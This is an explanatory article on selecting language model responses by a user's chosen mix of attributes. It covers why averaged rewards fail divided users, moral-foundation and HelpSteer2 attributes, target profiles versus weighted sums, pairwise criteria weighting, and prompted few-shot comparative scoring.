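# Steering language model responses to a chosen mix of attributes: prompted scoring compared with fine-tuned reward models

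## What it means to select responses by a mix of attributes

A language model can give many different answers to one question, and people often disagree about which is best. Selecting responses by a mix of attributes means choosing among those answers to suit a particular user. A scorer rates each answer on several qualities, such as care, correctness or verbosity, and a simple formula then picks the answer whose ratings best fit the balance the user wants. The scorer can be a general language model following written instructions or a model trained on ratings for this task.

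Suppose two women, Nadia and Ruth, each want to break off an engagement that their parents arranged, and each asks a chatbot how to tell her fiancé. The system has two answers ready. The first advises her to consult her parents, follow their wishes about the timing, and then tell him kindly that she is not ready for marriage, without mentioning that she has never loved him. The second advises her to tell him the whole truth tonight and let her parents know afterwards. Nadia cares most about sparing people pain and about her parents' authority, and she can live with a white lie, so the first answer suits her. Ruth wants honesty above everything and sees no reason to consult her parents, so the second is a better fit for her.

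The two women could agree that the first answer is gentler and more deferential and that the second is more honest. They differ only in how much of each quality they want. The approach depends on separating the ratings, which users can share, from each user's preferred mix of attributes.

The mix of attributes matters only when each answer scores higher than the others on at least one attribute. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) discusses another break-up question, whether to part as friends or burn one's bridges, in which the friendly answer scores higher on most of the moral attributes. Users who want more of each attribute would nearly all get that answer, so an average would serve them well enough.

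### Why an average score fails divided users

Developers commonly fit a chatbot to human preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high rewards. The comparisons from all raters go into one pool. As Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ depend only on the gap between their rewards:

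P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the question, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula has no term for the rater. If 60% of raters side with Nadia, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the first answer outscores the second for everyone, including Ruth. The gap would be the same if every rater were mildly torn and picked the first answer six times in ten, so a divided population and an undecided one produce the same score. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses the same 60/40 split, between raters who like directness and raters who like careful caveats, and argues that pooled training fits an "average user" who may not exist.

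Barreto and colleagues describe the loss as a game. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers the first answer. A system that must choose without knowing the user can satisfy at best max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of users, where E is the average over users. A system that chooses after the user is known reaches E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never smaller, and is larger whenever some users lean each way. In their example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, so always giving the popular answer satisfies 51%. Picking at random in proportion to popularity satisfies about 50%. If each person's preference is firm, choosing by user satisfies everyone.

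Pooling also loses information about how much an answer matters to the people it fails. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives. In the paper's hypothetical example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. If, for illustration, 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 10, mentioning it brings an average gain of 1.2 points, yet answers that mention it lose four comparisons in five.

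More comparisons of the same kind would not help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about who gave the labels. This holds even with only two options and two types of user, provided that choice probabilities vary continuously with reward.

Small groups fare worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived a lower bound on the distance between the reward parameters φ that pooled training yields and the parameters φᵤ that would suit a group u:

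‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

The group's share of the population is η, so the bound rises as the group shrinks. ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of other groups, and D caps the size of the features the reward model uses. In an experiment with movie reviews, most raters wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. The model that Chakraborty and colleagues trained on the single reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

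Selecting by a mix of attributes matters because raters disagree mainly for reasons other than mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings behind two datasets and found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these cases, most of the disagreement came from taste or from questions that could be read in two ways. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%.

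Reward models scored the two answers almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 ratings scored them an average of 1.57 points apart where raters agreed and 1.34 points apart where raters strongly favoured opposite answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), who built that dataset, dropped about 10% of their samples because raters disagreed too widely about helpfulness, though they acknowledged in *HelpSteer2* that such differences can reflect individual preference.

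A single score is enough when users agree. Barreto and colleagues show that, in this case, a model that distinguishes between users gains nothing and may need more training examples to reach the same accuracy. Selecting by a mix of attributes is therefore useful only to the extent that the system's users disagree.

### The parts that every method shares

Every method starts from a question and a set of candidate responses, from which the system picks one. A benchmark may supply a fixed pair. A live system can generate N responses and keep the one that scores highest, which engineers call best-of-N selection. In both settings, the system can't select an honest answer if none of the candidates is honest.

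Selection also requires attributes, which are the qualities a response can be rated on, and a statement of the wanted mix. The mix can be stated as a target profile, which lists the desired level of each attribute from 0 (low) to 1 (high), or as a set of attribute weights, which set how much each attribute counts in the overall choice. Ruth's profile would put honesty near 1 and authority near 0. A scorer then rates the candidates on the attributes, and a selection rule, usually a short formula, compares the ratings with the mix and returns one candidate. Adams and colleagues deliberately separate scoring from selection. Their language model only rates the candidates and a formula chooses among them, so the model's own leanings affect the choice less and anyone can inspect the ratings behind it.

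A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed to rate or compare responses without having been trained for it. The prompt names and defines an attribute and explains the scale. Changing the attribute means rewriting a few sentences. In Adams and colleagues' method, the judge rates all the candidates for a question side by side, and the prompt includes a few rated examples.

A reward model is a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on human or AI ratings or comparisons so that it can score responses. The classic kind returns one score and has the weakness described above. Wang and colleagues built one that returns five scores, one for each quality their raters judged. Such a model can supply the ratings for a mix just as a prompted judge can, but adding a sixth quality would require new labels and more training.

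Once either scorer is in place, it can serve a new user at inference time, when training is over and the model is in use, without changing any model weights. (Model weights are the internal numbers, often billions, that training sets, whereas attribute weights are the few numbers that describe what a user wants.) When Ruth takes over from Nadia, the ratings of the two answers stay the same and only the target profile changes. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides the research into methods that build varied preferences into a model's parameters during training and methods that steer its outputs at inference time, and puts Adams and colleagues in the second group.

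### Moral foundations and response qualities

Two families of attributes recur in this work. One comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues to explain why moral codes vary so much between cultures yet share themes. The theory describes what people find right and wrong, not how much weight each foundation deserves. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) had raters write rules of thumb that a chatbot's replies follow or break, and label each rule with any of six foundations. The sample rules here paraphrase their instructions to raters.

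| Foundation | A high-scoring response | A low-scoring response | Sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | protects people and shows kindness | does or endorses harm | Do not abuse your children |
| Fairness | treats people justly | cheats or discriminates | Do not steal |
| Liberty | leaves people free to decide | controls or oppresses | Let people practise their religion |
| Loyalty | stands by family, friends or group | betrays or abandons them | Be there for your family |
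| Authority | respects roles, rules and order | subverts them | Respect your teachers |
| Sanctity | upholds purity and restraint | degrades or corrupts | Do not take drugs |

People rely on these foundations to different degrees. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) reports four studies of the five foundations other than liberty. Liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three, while conservatives endorsed all five more evenly.

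The list is also open to revision, and in 2023 the theory's developers split fairness into equality and proportionality. Ruth's choice depends on honesty, which is not among the six. Ziems and colleagues knew of proposals for an honesty foundation but left it out, partly because they had not found it in an early look at their data. Their qualifying test for raters gives loyalty as the correct label for the rule that lying is wrong. A system restricted to the six foundations would have to record Ruth's wish for honesty as a wish for loyalty. Because loyalty also covers standing by one's family, the system might then give her Nadia's answer.

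The other family describes the response as a piece of writing. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities.

| Quality | Rating of 0 | Rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | misses what the user wanted | fully meets the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | entirely wrong | accurate, with nothing necessary left out |
| Coherence | impossible to follow | clear and consistent throughout |
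| Complexity | words that a child understands | the language of a specialist |
| Verbosity | as short as it could be | long and detailed for what the user asked |

Almost everyone wants responses that rate as high as possible on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Reasonable users differ on how complex and verbose a response should be, because neither end of those scales is inherently better. Verbosity also depends on the question. For a yes-or-no question, a one-word reply is succinct, and a reply that repeats the question and explains the answer is verbose.

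The five qualities are correlated to different degrees. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, and between helpfulness and verbosity it is 0.06. A user can therefore ask for short answers with little loss of helpfulness, but very few answers would fit a profile with high helpfulness and low correctness. Scores also depend on how each quality is defined. Wang and colleagues' raters judged complexity mainly by vocabulary and sentence structure, while Adams and colleagues define it in their prompts as intellectual depth, so a deep answer in plain words would score differently under the two.

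### Steering as one kind of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the wider project of building AI systems that can represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) described three ways a model can do this. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model gives a response that faithfully reflects an attribute or perspective given with the question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would.

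The engagement question shows how the three kinds of pluralism differ. An Overton-pluralistic reply would present both the gentle and the candid approach and let the user decide. A distributionally pluralistic model, matched to a population that splits 60/40, would give Ruth the answer she dislikes six times in ten, which could help simulate a survey but wouldn't help her. Steering gives her the candid answer every time. Selecting by a mix of attributes is a form of steering, and the other two kinds of pluralism need different methods. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this division and places personalisation under steerable pluralism.

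Steering requires someone to decide which attributes users may adjust, and Sorensen and colleagues would rule out some, such as hate speech. They also warn that attributes defined too broadly can reduce people to stereotypes. Gârbacea favours personalisation but lists filter bubbles and psychological manipulation among its dangers, and would let preferences vary only within fixed safety limits.

Adding up weighted attributes also assumes that more of one can make up for less of another. Sorensen and colleagues note that many philosophers who believe in plural values reject this assumption. If Ruth believes that no amount of kindness makes up for a lie, a weighted sum will misrepresent her view unless the selection rule first discards every answer below a minimum level of honesty.

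## Stating the mix as numbers

Someone has to write Ruth's preference for honesty as numbers before a selection rule can use it. These numbers can be a target profile or a set of attribute weights, and the two can lead to different choices from the same scores.

### Matching a level or rewarding more

Adams and colleagues choose by target profile. Their judge scores every candidate from 0 to 100 on each attribute, and they divide the scores by 100 to put them on the profile's scale. The rule then picks the candidate at the smallest Euclidean distance from the profile, which is straight-line distance extended to any number of dimensions:

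distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + … + (sₖ − tₖ)²]

Here sᵢ is the candidate's score on attribute i, tᵢ is the target level, and k is the number of attributes. Squaring the differences penalizes an overshoot as much as an equal shortfall.

The rule has a precedent in psychology. In Coombs's ideal point model, as described in *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), each person has a favourite point in a space of qualities and prefers whichever item is closer to it. For example, someone who takes one spoonful of sugar in tea dislikes both none and three. *PAL* fits such points to people's past comparisons, but a neural network learns the space, so its axes may not match attributes a user could name.

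Attribute weights usually enter a weighted sum, and the candidate with the highest total wins:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), for instance, represents a user by two weights, one on helpfulness and one on verbosity. The longer of two otherwise equal answers always scores higher if the verbosity weight is positive, and the shorter one does if it is negative, so no weight can represent a preference for medium length.

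A target profile works well for requesting medium length, but it can penalize answers for being too correct. If the correctness target is 0.8, an answer that scores 0.8 ranks above a fully correct one. Setting the target to 1 avoids this, because no score can exceed 1.

Wang and colleagues used both a profile and a weighted sum. In the profile they gave a model for writing answers, they set helpfulness, correctness and coherence to the maximum of 4 and complexity and verbosity to 2, which gave better answers than setting all five to 4. To rank candidates for further training, they used the weighted sum 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, leaving out complexity and verbosity.

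A weighted distance combines the two forms:

weighted distance = √[w₁(s₁ − t₁)² + w₂(s₂ − t₂)² + … + wₖ(sₖ − tₖ)²]

The profile sets a target level for each attribute, and the weights set how much missing each target counts. Adams and colleagues give all attributes in a profile equal weight and leave unequal weights to future work. Seven levels for each of the six moral foundations allow 117,649 profiles, and they could select answers for all of them from one stored set of scores.

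### One pair of answers, two choices

Suppose Nadia has ended her engagement and asks how to return the gifts. Answer A comforts her at length but offers few practical steps. Answer B gives a clear plan in a plainer tone and defers slightly more to her parents.

| | Care | Helpfulness | Authority | Distance to target | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
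| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Target profile | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | | |
| Attribute weights | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |

A misses the target by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so its distance is √(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.44. B misses only on helpfulness, by 0.1, so its distance is 0.1 and it ranks first under the distance rule. A's weighted sum is 0.54 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.72 and B's is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.64, so A ranks first by weighted sum.

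Care is set to 0.6 in both lists, but the number means different things. In the profile, it describes a moderately warm answer, so A's extra warmth counts against A. As a weight, it makes care three times as important as each of the other two attributes, so the same warmth puts A ahead of B. An interface with a slider marked "care" has to make clear whether the user is setting the profile value or the weight. Using both lists in the weighted distance gives 0.27 for A and 0.04 for B, so B is again the closer match.

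A's lead in the weighted sum is also fragile. A leads by 0.08 and care has a weight of 0.6, so if the judge had scored A's care 0.14 lower, at 0.76, A's total would have been 0.636 and B would have won. An error of that size is small compared with the effect of one rater in Adams and colleagues' moral benchmark. Three raters decide each label there, and if one of them switches from "agrees" to "neither", the label moves by a sixth, or about 0.17.

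The same error doesn't change the choice when the system picks the answer closest to the target. A lower care score brings A nearer to the target, but even a perfect match on care would leave it 0.32 away. A single scoring error would reverse the choice only if the judge misjudged B's care or authority by more than 0.42. With a care target of 0.9, however, the two answers would tie, and even a small error could decide between them. A system can compute the margin for each choice and flag the narrow ones.

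### How the numbers can mislead

A weight's influence depends on how widely its attribute's scores vary. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.27 on a scale from 0 to 4, while coherence scores have one of 0.65 because most responses were coherent. Coherence has 24% of the total weight in Wang and colleagues' sum, but its share falls to about 14% when each weight is multiplied by the standard deviation of its attribute's scores. Dividing each score by its attribute's standard deviation removes this distortion.

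Another remedy is swing weighting, which the UK government describes in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*. It weights each criterion by both its general importance and the gap between the best and worst options on that criterion. Nadia would ask whether 0.3 more care is worth 0.4 less helpfulness and 0.1 less deference, which is easier to answer than how much care matters in the abstract.

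When attributes are correlated, a weighted mix can count one quality twice. Helpfulness and correctness are highly correlated in HelpSteer2, so a user who weights its five attributes equally gives two-fifths of the weight to nearly the same thing. Distance formulas have the same problem, because they count a miss on the shared quality twice. The halo effect can strengthen the correlation, because a judge's general impression of a response pulls its separate scores closer together.

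Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare this to a doctor who treats two blood markers of inflammation as independent evidence. Their rubrics are written lists of criteria that a response either meets or fails. Their remedy, called whitening, is to estimate the correlations between criteria from unlabelled responses, transform the scores to remove those correlations, and weight the transformed scores equally. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, a GPT-4o judge picked the better answer 70.0% of the time with equal weights, 72.4% with weights that a model assigned and 73.3% with whitened weights.

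The choice of criteria mattered much more than the weights. With criteria that a model wrote without seeing any sample answers, the same judge scored 42.9%, well below the 55.6% it reached with no criteria. Whitening corrects for overlap but doesn't account for a user's priorities, which would have to come from elsewhere.

Some attributes vary little among answers to the same question. *Poolwise* (2026) found that differences between questions account for 64% of the variation in HelpSteer2's complexity ratings, but only 2% of the variation in its helpfulness ratings. A weight on complexity will therefore rarely change which answer is chosen.

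An irrelevant attribute does no harm if every candidate receives the same score on it, because it adds the same amount to every total or squared distance. Noise in those scores, however, can affect the ranking. Suppose respect for authority has no bearing on a question, but the judge scores two answers 0.45 and 0.60 when both deserve a neutral 0.5. If the profile sets authority at 1, the squared gaps are 0.30 and 0.16. That difference of 0.14 is larger than the 0.09 penalty for missing a relevant target by 0.3. Dropping the attribute for that question solves the problem, but the system must first detect that it is irrelevant. The labels in Adams and colleagues' moral benchmark don't help with this, because a 0.5 can mean that the moral doesn't apply, that the response is neutral, or that the raters' scores cancelled each other out.

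A weighted sum also can't select some balanced answers, whatever the weights, even when no other answer beats them on both attributes. Suppose three answers score as follows on honesty and care: a blunt one (0.9, 0.2), a soothing one (0.2, 0.9) and a compromise (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, the compromise totals 0.50 and the others 0.55 each. Shifting weight toward either attribute raises the total of the answer that scores highest on it, while the compromise stays at 0.50. The distance rule selects the compromise when the target is (0.5, 0.5).

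The weighted Tchebycheff rule can also reach such compromises. It scores each candidate only by its largest weighted gap from an ideal point and picks the candidate with the smallest score. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights of 0.5, the score is 0.25 for the compromise and 0.40 for the others. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026), which uses such rules to design materials, places this rule and the weighted sum at opposite ends of one family of formulas.

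The limit matters less often than you would expect from the geometry. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which tunes the software around AI agents for several goals at once, notes that it matters only when the goals conflict. In one of its tests, a single design was best on both goals. The limit can't arise with only two candidates, because putting all the weight on an attribute where one answer leads selects that answer. It can arise in best-of-N selection with three or more.

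### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to get the weights is to ask the user. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared what people say they want with what they reward, using PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants reported how much seven attributes mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants who said an attribute mattered to them tended to give higher ratings to models that other people saw as having more of it. Their ratings showed no such link with simple text measurements meant to represent the attribute. Stated weights should therefore work better with scores that reflect how readers perceive an answer than with such measurements.

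Requests in the participants' own words were more informative. People who had asked for brevity gave length less weight in their ratings, even if they had asked in a previous conversation, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

Past choices are another source. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), logistic regression finds the weights that best predict which of two answers, A or B, a judge picked:

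P(picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ)

Each dᵢ records how the answers compare on attribute i, σ is the logistic function, and b is a constant that captures any general leaning towards the answer labelled A. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum as the reward, plus the constant b and separate weights for each judge. Cao and colleagues fitted it to 21 language models acting as judges, and the same method would work for a person who has made enough choices. Fitting the weights to outside labels instead brought the judges' choices closer to those labels.

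Weights fitted to one set of choices may not carry over to another. One model in the study, Gemma-3-27B, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Verbose responses tended to be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another. When attributes are strongly correlated, as helpfulness and correctness are, the regression can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions, so their separate weights are weak evidence of which one mattered.

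If a user has neither stated a preference nor left a record of choices, a language model can propose the weights. Many systems skip this step and weight all criteria equally. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that equal weights ignore how reliably a model can judge each criterion, since tone is harder to assess than length. Low reliability is a reason to trust a score less, but it doesn't change how much Nadia wants a kind answer.

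### Asking which criterion matters more

Equal weights can give the wrong answer a higher score. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, describe a wrong answer about the capital of France that outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing, each of which counts as much as being correct. In another of their cases, an answer outscores a more informative one because a single recommendation earns credit under three overlapping criteria.

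Asking a model for numerical weights requires it to judge all the criteria at once. Yang and colleagues' alternative, importance-aware criteria weighting (ICW), has the model compare two criteria at a time and say which should carry more weight in grading answers to the question. The model sees each pair in both orders. If it names the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed ratio. If the verdicts disagree or the model is neutral, the ratio is 1. The results fill a comparison matrix. If care beats helpfulness and authority, helpfulness beats authority, and α is 2, the matrix is:

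| | Care | Helpfulness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Helpfulness | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Authority | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector, the list of positive numbers w that the matrix M only rescales:

Mw = λw

λ is the largest eigenvalue, and the method scales w so that its entries add up to 1. The weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, which give Nadia's two answers totals of 0.678 and 0.674, almost a tie. With α at 3, care's weight rises to 0.58 and A's total is 0.05 higher. The choice depends on both the order of importance and α, which determines how much the order counts.

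With K criteria, the eigenvalue λ equals K if all the ratios are exactly consistent, and exceeds K otherwise. The consistency index, (λ − K)/(K − 1), measures the excess, and dividing it by the average index of random matrices gives the consistency ratio. In the example, λ is 3.05 and the ratio is about 0.05. If authority had ranked above care, the three judgments would have formed a circle, λ would be 3.5, the ratio would exceed 0.4, and all three weights would be equal. The usual limit for the ratio is 0.1, according to *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026). When the ratio is above a chosen threshold, ICW shows the model its earlier verdicts and reasons and repeats the comparisons. It keeps the new matrix only if the ratio falls.

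The mathematics comes from the analytic hierarchy process, a method for human decision-making that Thomas Saaty published in 1977. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses*, had already used it with GPT-4 and an older model to compare answers. They skipped the comparisons between criteria because the models tended to output "almost the same", and instead used a ranking the model had produced earlier.

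Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six sets of answer pairs with known preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 set the weights and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite checked the criteria. Every method used the same criteria and checks, so only the weights differed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method ranked the preferred answer higher.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Direct numerical weights | Whitened weights (Shen and colleagues) | ICW |
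|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

ICW gained 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights, while direct numerical weights gained less than one point and did worse than equal weights on two benchmarks. ICW's average lead over whitened weights was only about one point. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate ICW's results, although accuracy changed little for any α of 2 or more.

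Accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, below the result for equal weights, when the model compared all pairs in a single prompt instead of one pair at a time. Removing the consistency check lowered accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions from 81.8% to 80.4%.

Better weights also improved training. Yang and colleagues used the weighted scores as rewards to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, rose from 16.7% to 23.5% with ICW, but only to 19.1% with equal weights.

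Comparing K criteria takes K(K − 1) queries per round, so ten criteria need 90. GPT-4.1's input averaged between 40,000 and 186,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, depending on the benchmark, although each question needs only one set of weights for all its candidate answers.

A more basic limitation of ICW for steering is that Nadia and Ruth would receive the same weights if they asked the same question, because its prompt requires the model to rely only on the question and the criteria and never to guess at human preferences. The pairwise method could still work for them if they made the comparisons themselves, as Saaty intended. They would need only three comparisons for three attributes and fifteen for the six moral foundations.

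## Scoring and selecting responses with a prompt

A target profile is useful only if the candidate answers are scored on the same attributes. Adams and colleagues get those scores from a prompted judge, using a method they call few-shot comparative regression. The judge predicts numbers ("regression") and scores the candidates side by side ("comparative"), with rated examples, also called in-context examples, in its prompt ("few-shot").

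### The procedure, step by step

The procedure starts from a question, its candidate responses, a target profile and a store of rated answers to other questions.

1. Define one attribute and its scale. The prompt names the attribute, defines it in a sentence and describes a high-scoring and a low-scoring response. It then gives the meaning of three scores: 0 for a strong lack of the attribute, 50 for neutral and 100 for a perfect demonstration. These fixed points give a score the same meaning from one question to the next.
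2. Show all the candidates together. The prompt gives the question and then every candidate, each with a letter. The judge can compare them directly, and one call scores them all.
3. Add five rated examples. Adams and colleagues pick the most similar questions from the store with BERT, an early language model that turns texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare. Between them, the examples must include every level of the rating scale, which has seven levels for the moral foundations and five for HelpSteer2. Similar questions make the examples relevant, and full coverage shows the judge what a low score looks like as well as a high one.
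4. Require a reason before the score. A language model writes its output in order, so a reason that comes first can shape the score, while one that comes afterwards can only defend it. The reason also gives people something to check.
5. Fix the output format. Adams and colleagues use a software library, Outlines, that blocks any output outside a set structure, so a program can always read the scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses five language models as graders, applies the same kind of constraint and retries a failed call up to three times.
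6. Take five samples and average the scores. The judge runs at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds some randomness to its choice of words. Averaging reduces chance variation, but it can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. For judges that return a choice instead of a number, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes a majority vote over several samples.
7. Divide the averages by 100 to match the profile's scale. Adams and colleagues ask the judge for scores up to 100 because that scale is more common and allows finer distinctions.
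8. Repeat for each attribute in the profile, with a new definition and new examples. Six attributes with five samples each take 30 calls, however many candidates there are.
9. Select the candidate closest to the profile. The distance formula does this without another call to the judge.

Adams and colleagues' published code keeps the scoring method and the target profile in separate files, so a user can change one without changing the other. The code includes rated examples for HelpSteer2, but for the moral foundations, users must first accept the Moral Integrity Corpus's terms and download the data themselves.

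### The care prompt for the break-up question

Adams and colleagues include a full prompt for scoring responses to the question of whether to part as friends or burn one's bridges. The prompt defines care as protecting others from harm and promoting well-being through kindness. Responses score high for showing compassion and low for showing harm.

In the following example, someone asks how to force their husband to make friends, and whether to threaten him with a break-up. An answer that suggests telling him the relationship is over has a care score of 17, while one that suggests a serious conversation about how the asker feels has a score of 67.

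These scores come from three human annotations per answer. An annotation counts as +1 if the answer agrees with a rule of thumb about care, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 otherwise. Adams and colleagues add the three values and rescale the total:

label = (total + 3) / 6

The threatening answer disagrees with two rules, one about patience with loved ones and one against emotional manipulation, so its label is (−2 + 3)/6, or 0.17. The gentler answer agrees with one rule, so its label is (1 + 3)/6, or 0.67. A template also turns these annotations into the example's reasons, each consisting of a statement that the response agrees or disagrees with a care rule, followed by the rule's text.

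For the break-up question, the judge scores the friendly answer 83, explaining that it is good to end a relationship respectfully. It scores the bridge-burning answer 0, explaining that the answer goes against avoiding fights. The wording and scores follow the pattern of the examples (83 is one of the seven levels), but the reasons don't account for the size of the scores. Under the arithmetic behind the examples, agreement with one rule would give 67 and disagreement with one rule would give 33. Readers can use the reasons to check whether the judge interpreted the answers correctly, but not to recalculate the scores.

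If care is the only attribute in the profile, the method selects the friendly answer for any target above 0.415, the midpoint between the two answers' scores of 0.83 and 0. A user with a target of 0.3 would get the bridge-burning answer, because its score is 0.3 from the target and the friendly answer's is 0.53.

HelpSteer2 has ratings but no rules of thumb, so Adams and colleagues had a small model, Mistral-7B, write reasons for the ratings. They gave it the question, the response and the start of a sentence, such as "The response is very helpful because", and kept the first sentence it produced. The model was explaining an existing rating, so its reasons may differ from the raters' own. Adams and colleagues suggest that people vet these reasons in future work.

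Anyone who adapts the prompt should also check that the fixed points suit the attribute. The care prompt describes the bottom of the scale in two ways, as harm and as a strong lack of care, so a cold but harmless answer could reasonably score 0 or 50. In the same template, a score of 50 for verbosity would mean "neutral with respect to verbosity", which doesn't specify a length. The judge then has to work out from the rated examples what these scores mean.

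### Choices in the scoring prompt

The judge could instead rate each answer alone. Adams and colleagues wrote a prompt for this that shows one answer and no examples, and with it the friendly answer scores 100 instead of 83. The missing examples may explain part of the difference, but a kinder answer could not score higher than 100. A judge that rates answers alone can also give several of them the same score, and the selection rule then has no basis for choosing between them.

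An advantage of rating each answer alone is that its score doesn't depend on the other candidates, so a system can add a ninth without rating the first eight again. With comparative scoring, a new candidate can shift all the scores, so the judge should rate the whole set again. The order of the candidates can matter too. When Kim, Hyeon and colleagues tested language models on pairs of texts for *VALUEFLOW* (2026), several consistently favoured the text in one position. Shuffling the order between the five samples would spread this bias across the candidates.

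A single call could also cover all the attributes, which saves calls but can blur the differences between attributes. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a condition that an ideal judge would meet:

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

The judge should give a conversation the same verdict on a criterion whatever other criteria are in the prompt. Developers can check this by scoring the conversation on care alone, then on care, honesty and authority together, and comparing the two care scores.

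In *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, GPT-4o did clearly worse on every measure when it judged all the criteria in one pass. *Multi-Crit* attributes this to each verdict influencing the next as the model writes, so that the same response tends to win on every criterion. This would undermine steering, because Nadia and Ruth would usually get the same advice.

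Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also used one criterion per call in the main tests of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, because of the halo effect. This multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria, but the cost rises by a much smaller factor. Their main conclusions also held when the judges scored whole rubrics, so the choice may matter less for newer models than it did for GPT-4o. Decision models, a newer kind of judge, read the whole rubric in one request and return a probability for each permitted answer. They write no text, so they can't give a reason before the score.

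Pairwise choices are the main alternative to ratings, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses both. With its rating prompt, the judge model gives one number from 0 to 100 that covers helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, with no explanation. With its pairwise prompt, the judge picks the better of two responses or declares a tie, and gives a confidence rating. Both prompts combine several qualities into one verdict, so steering would require rewriting them to cover one attribute at a time.

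Kim and colleagues compared ratings with rankings on values from Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values, such as benevolence, security and hedonism. For each value, several language models rated 10,000 texts on a scale from −10 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support).

| | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models on the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Rate at which scores switched between support and opposition | 48% | 29% |
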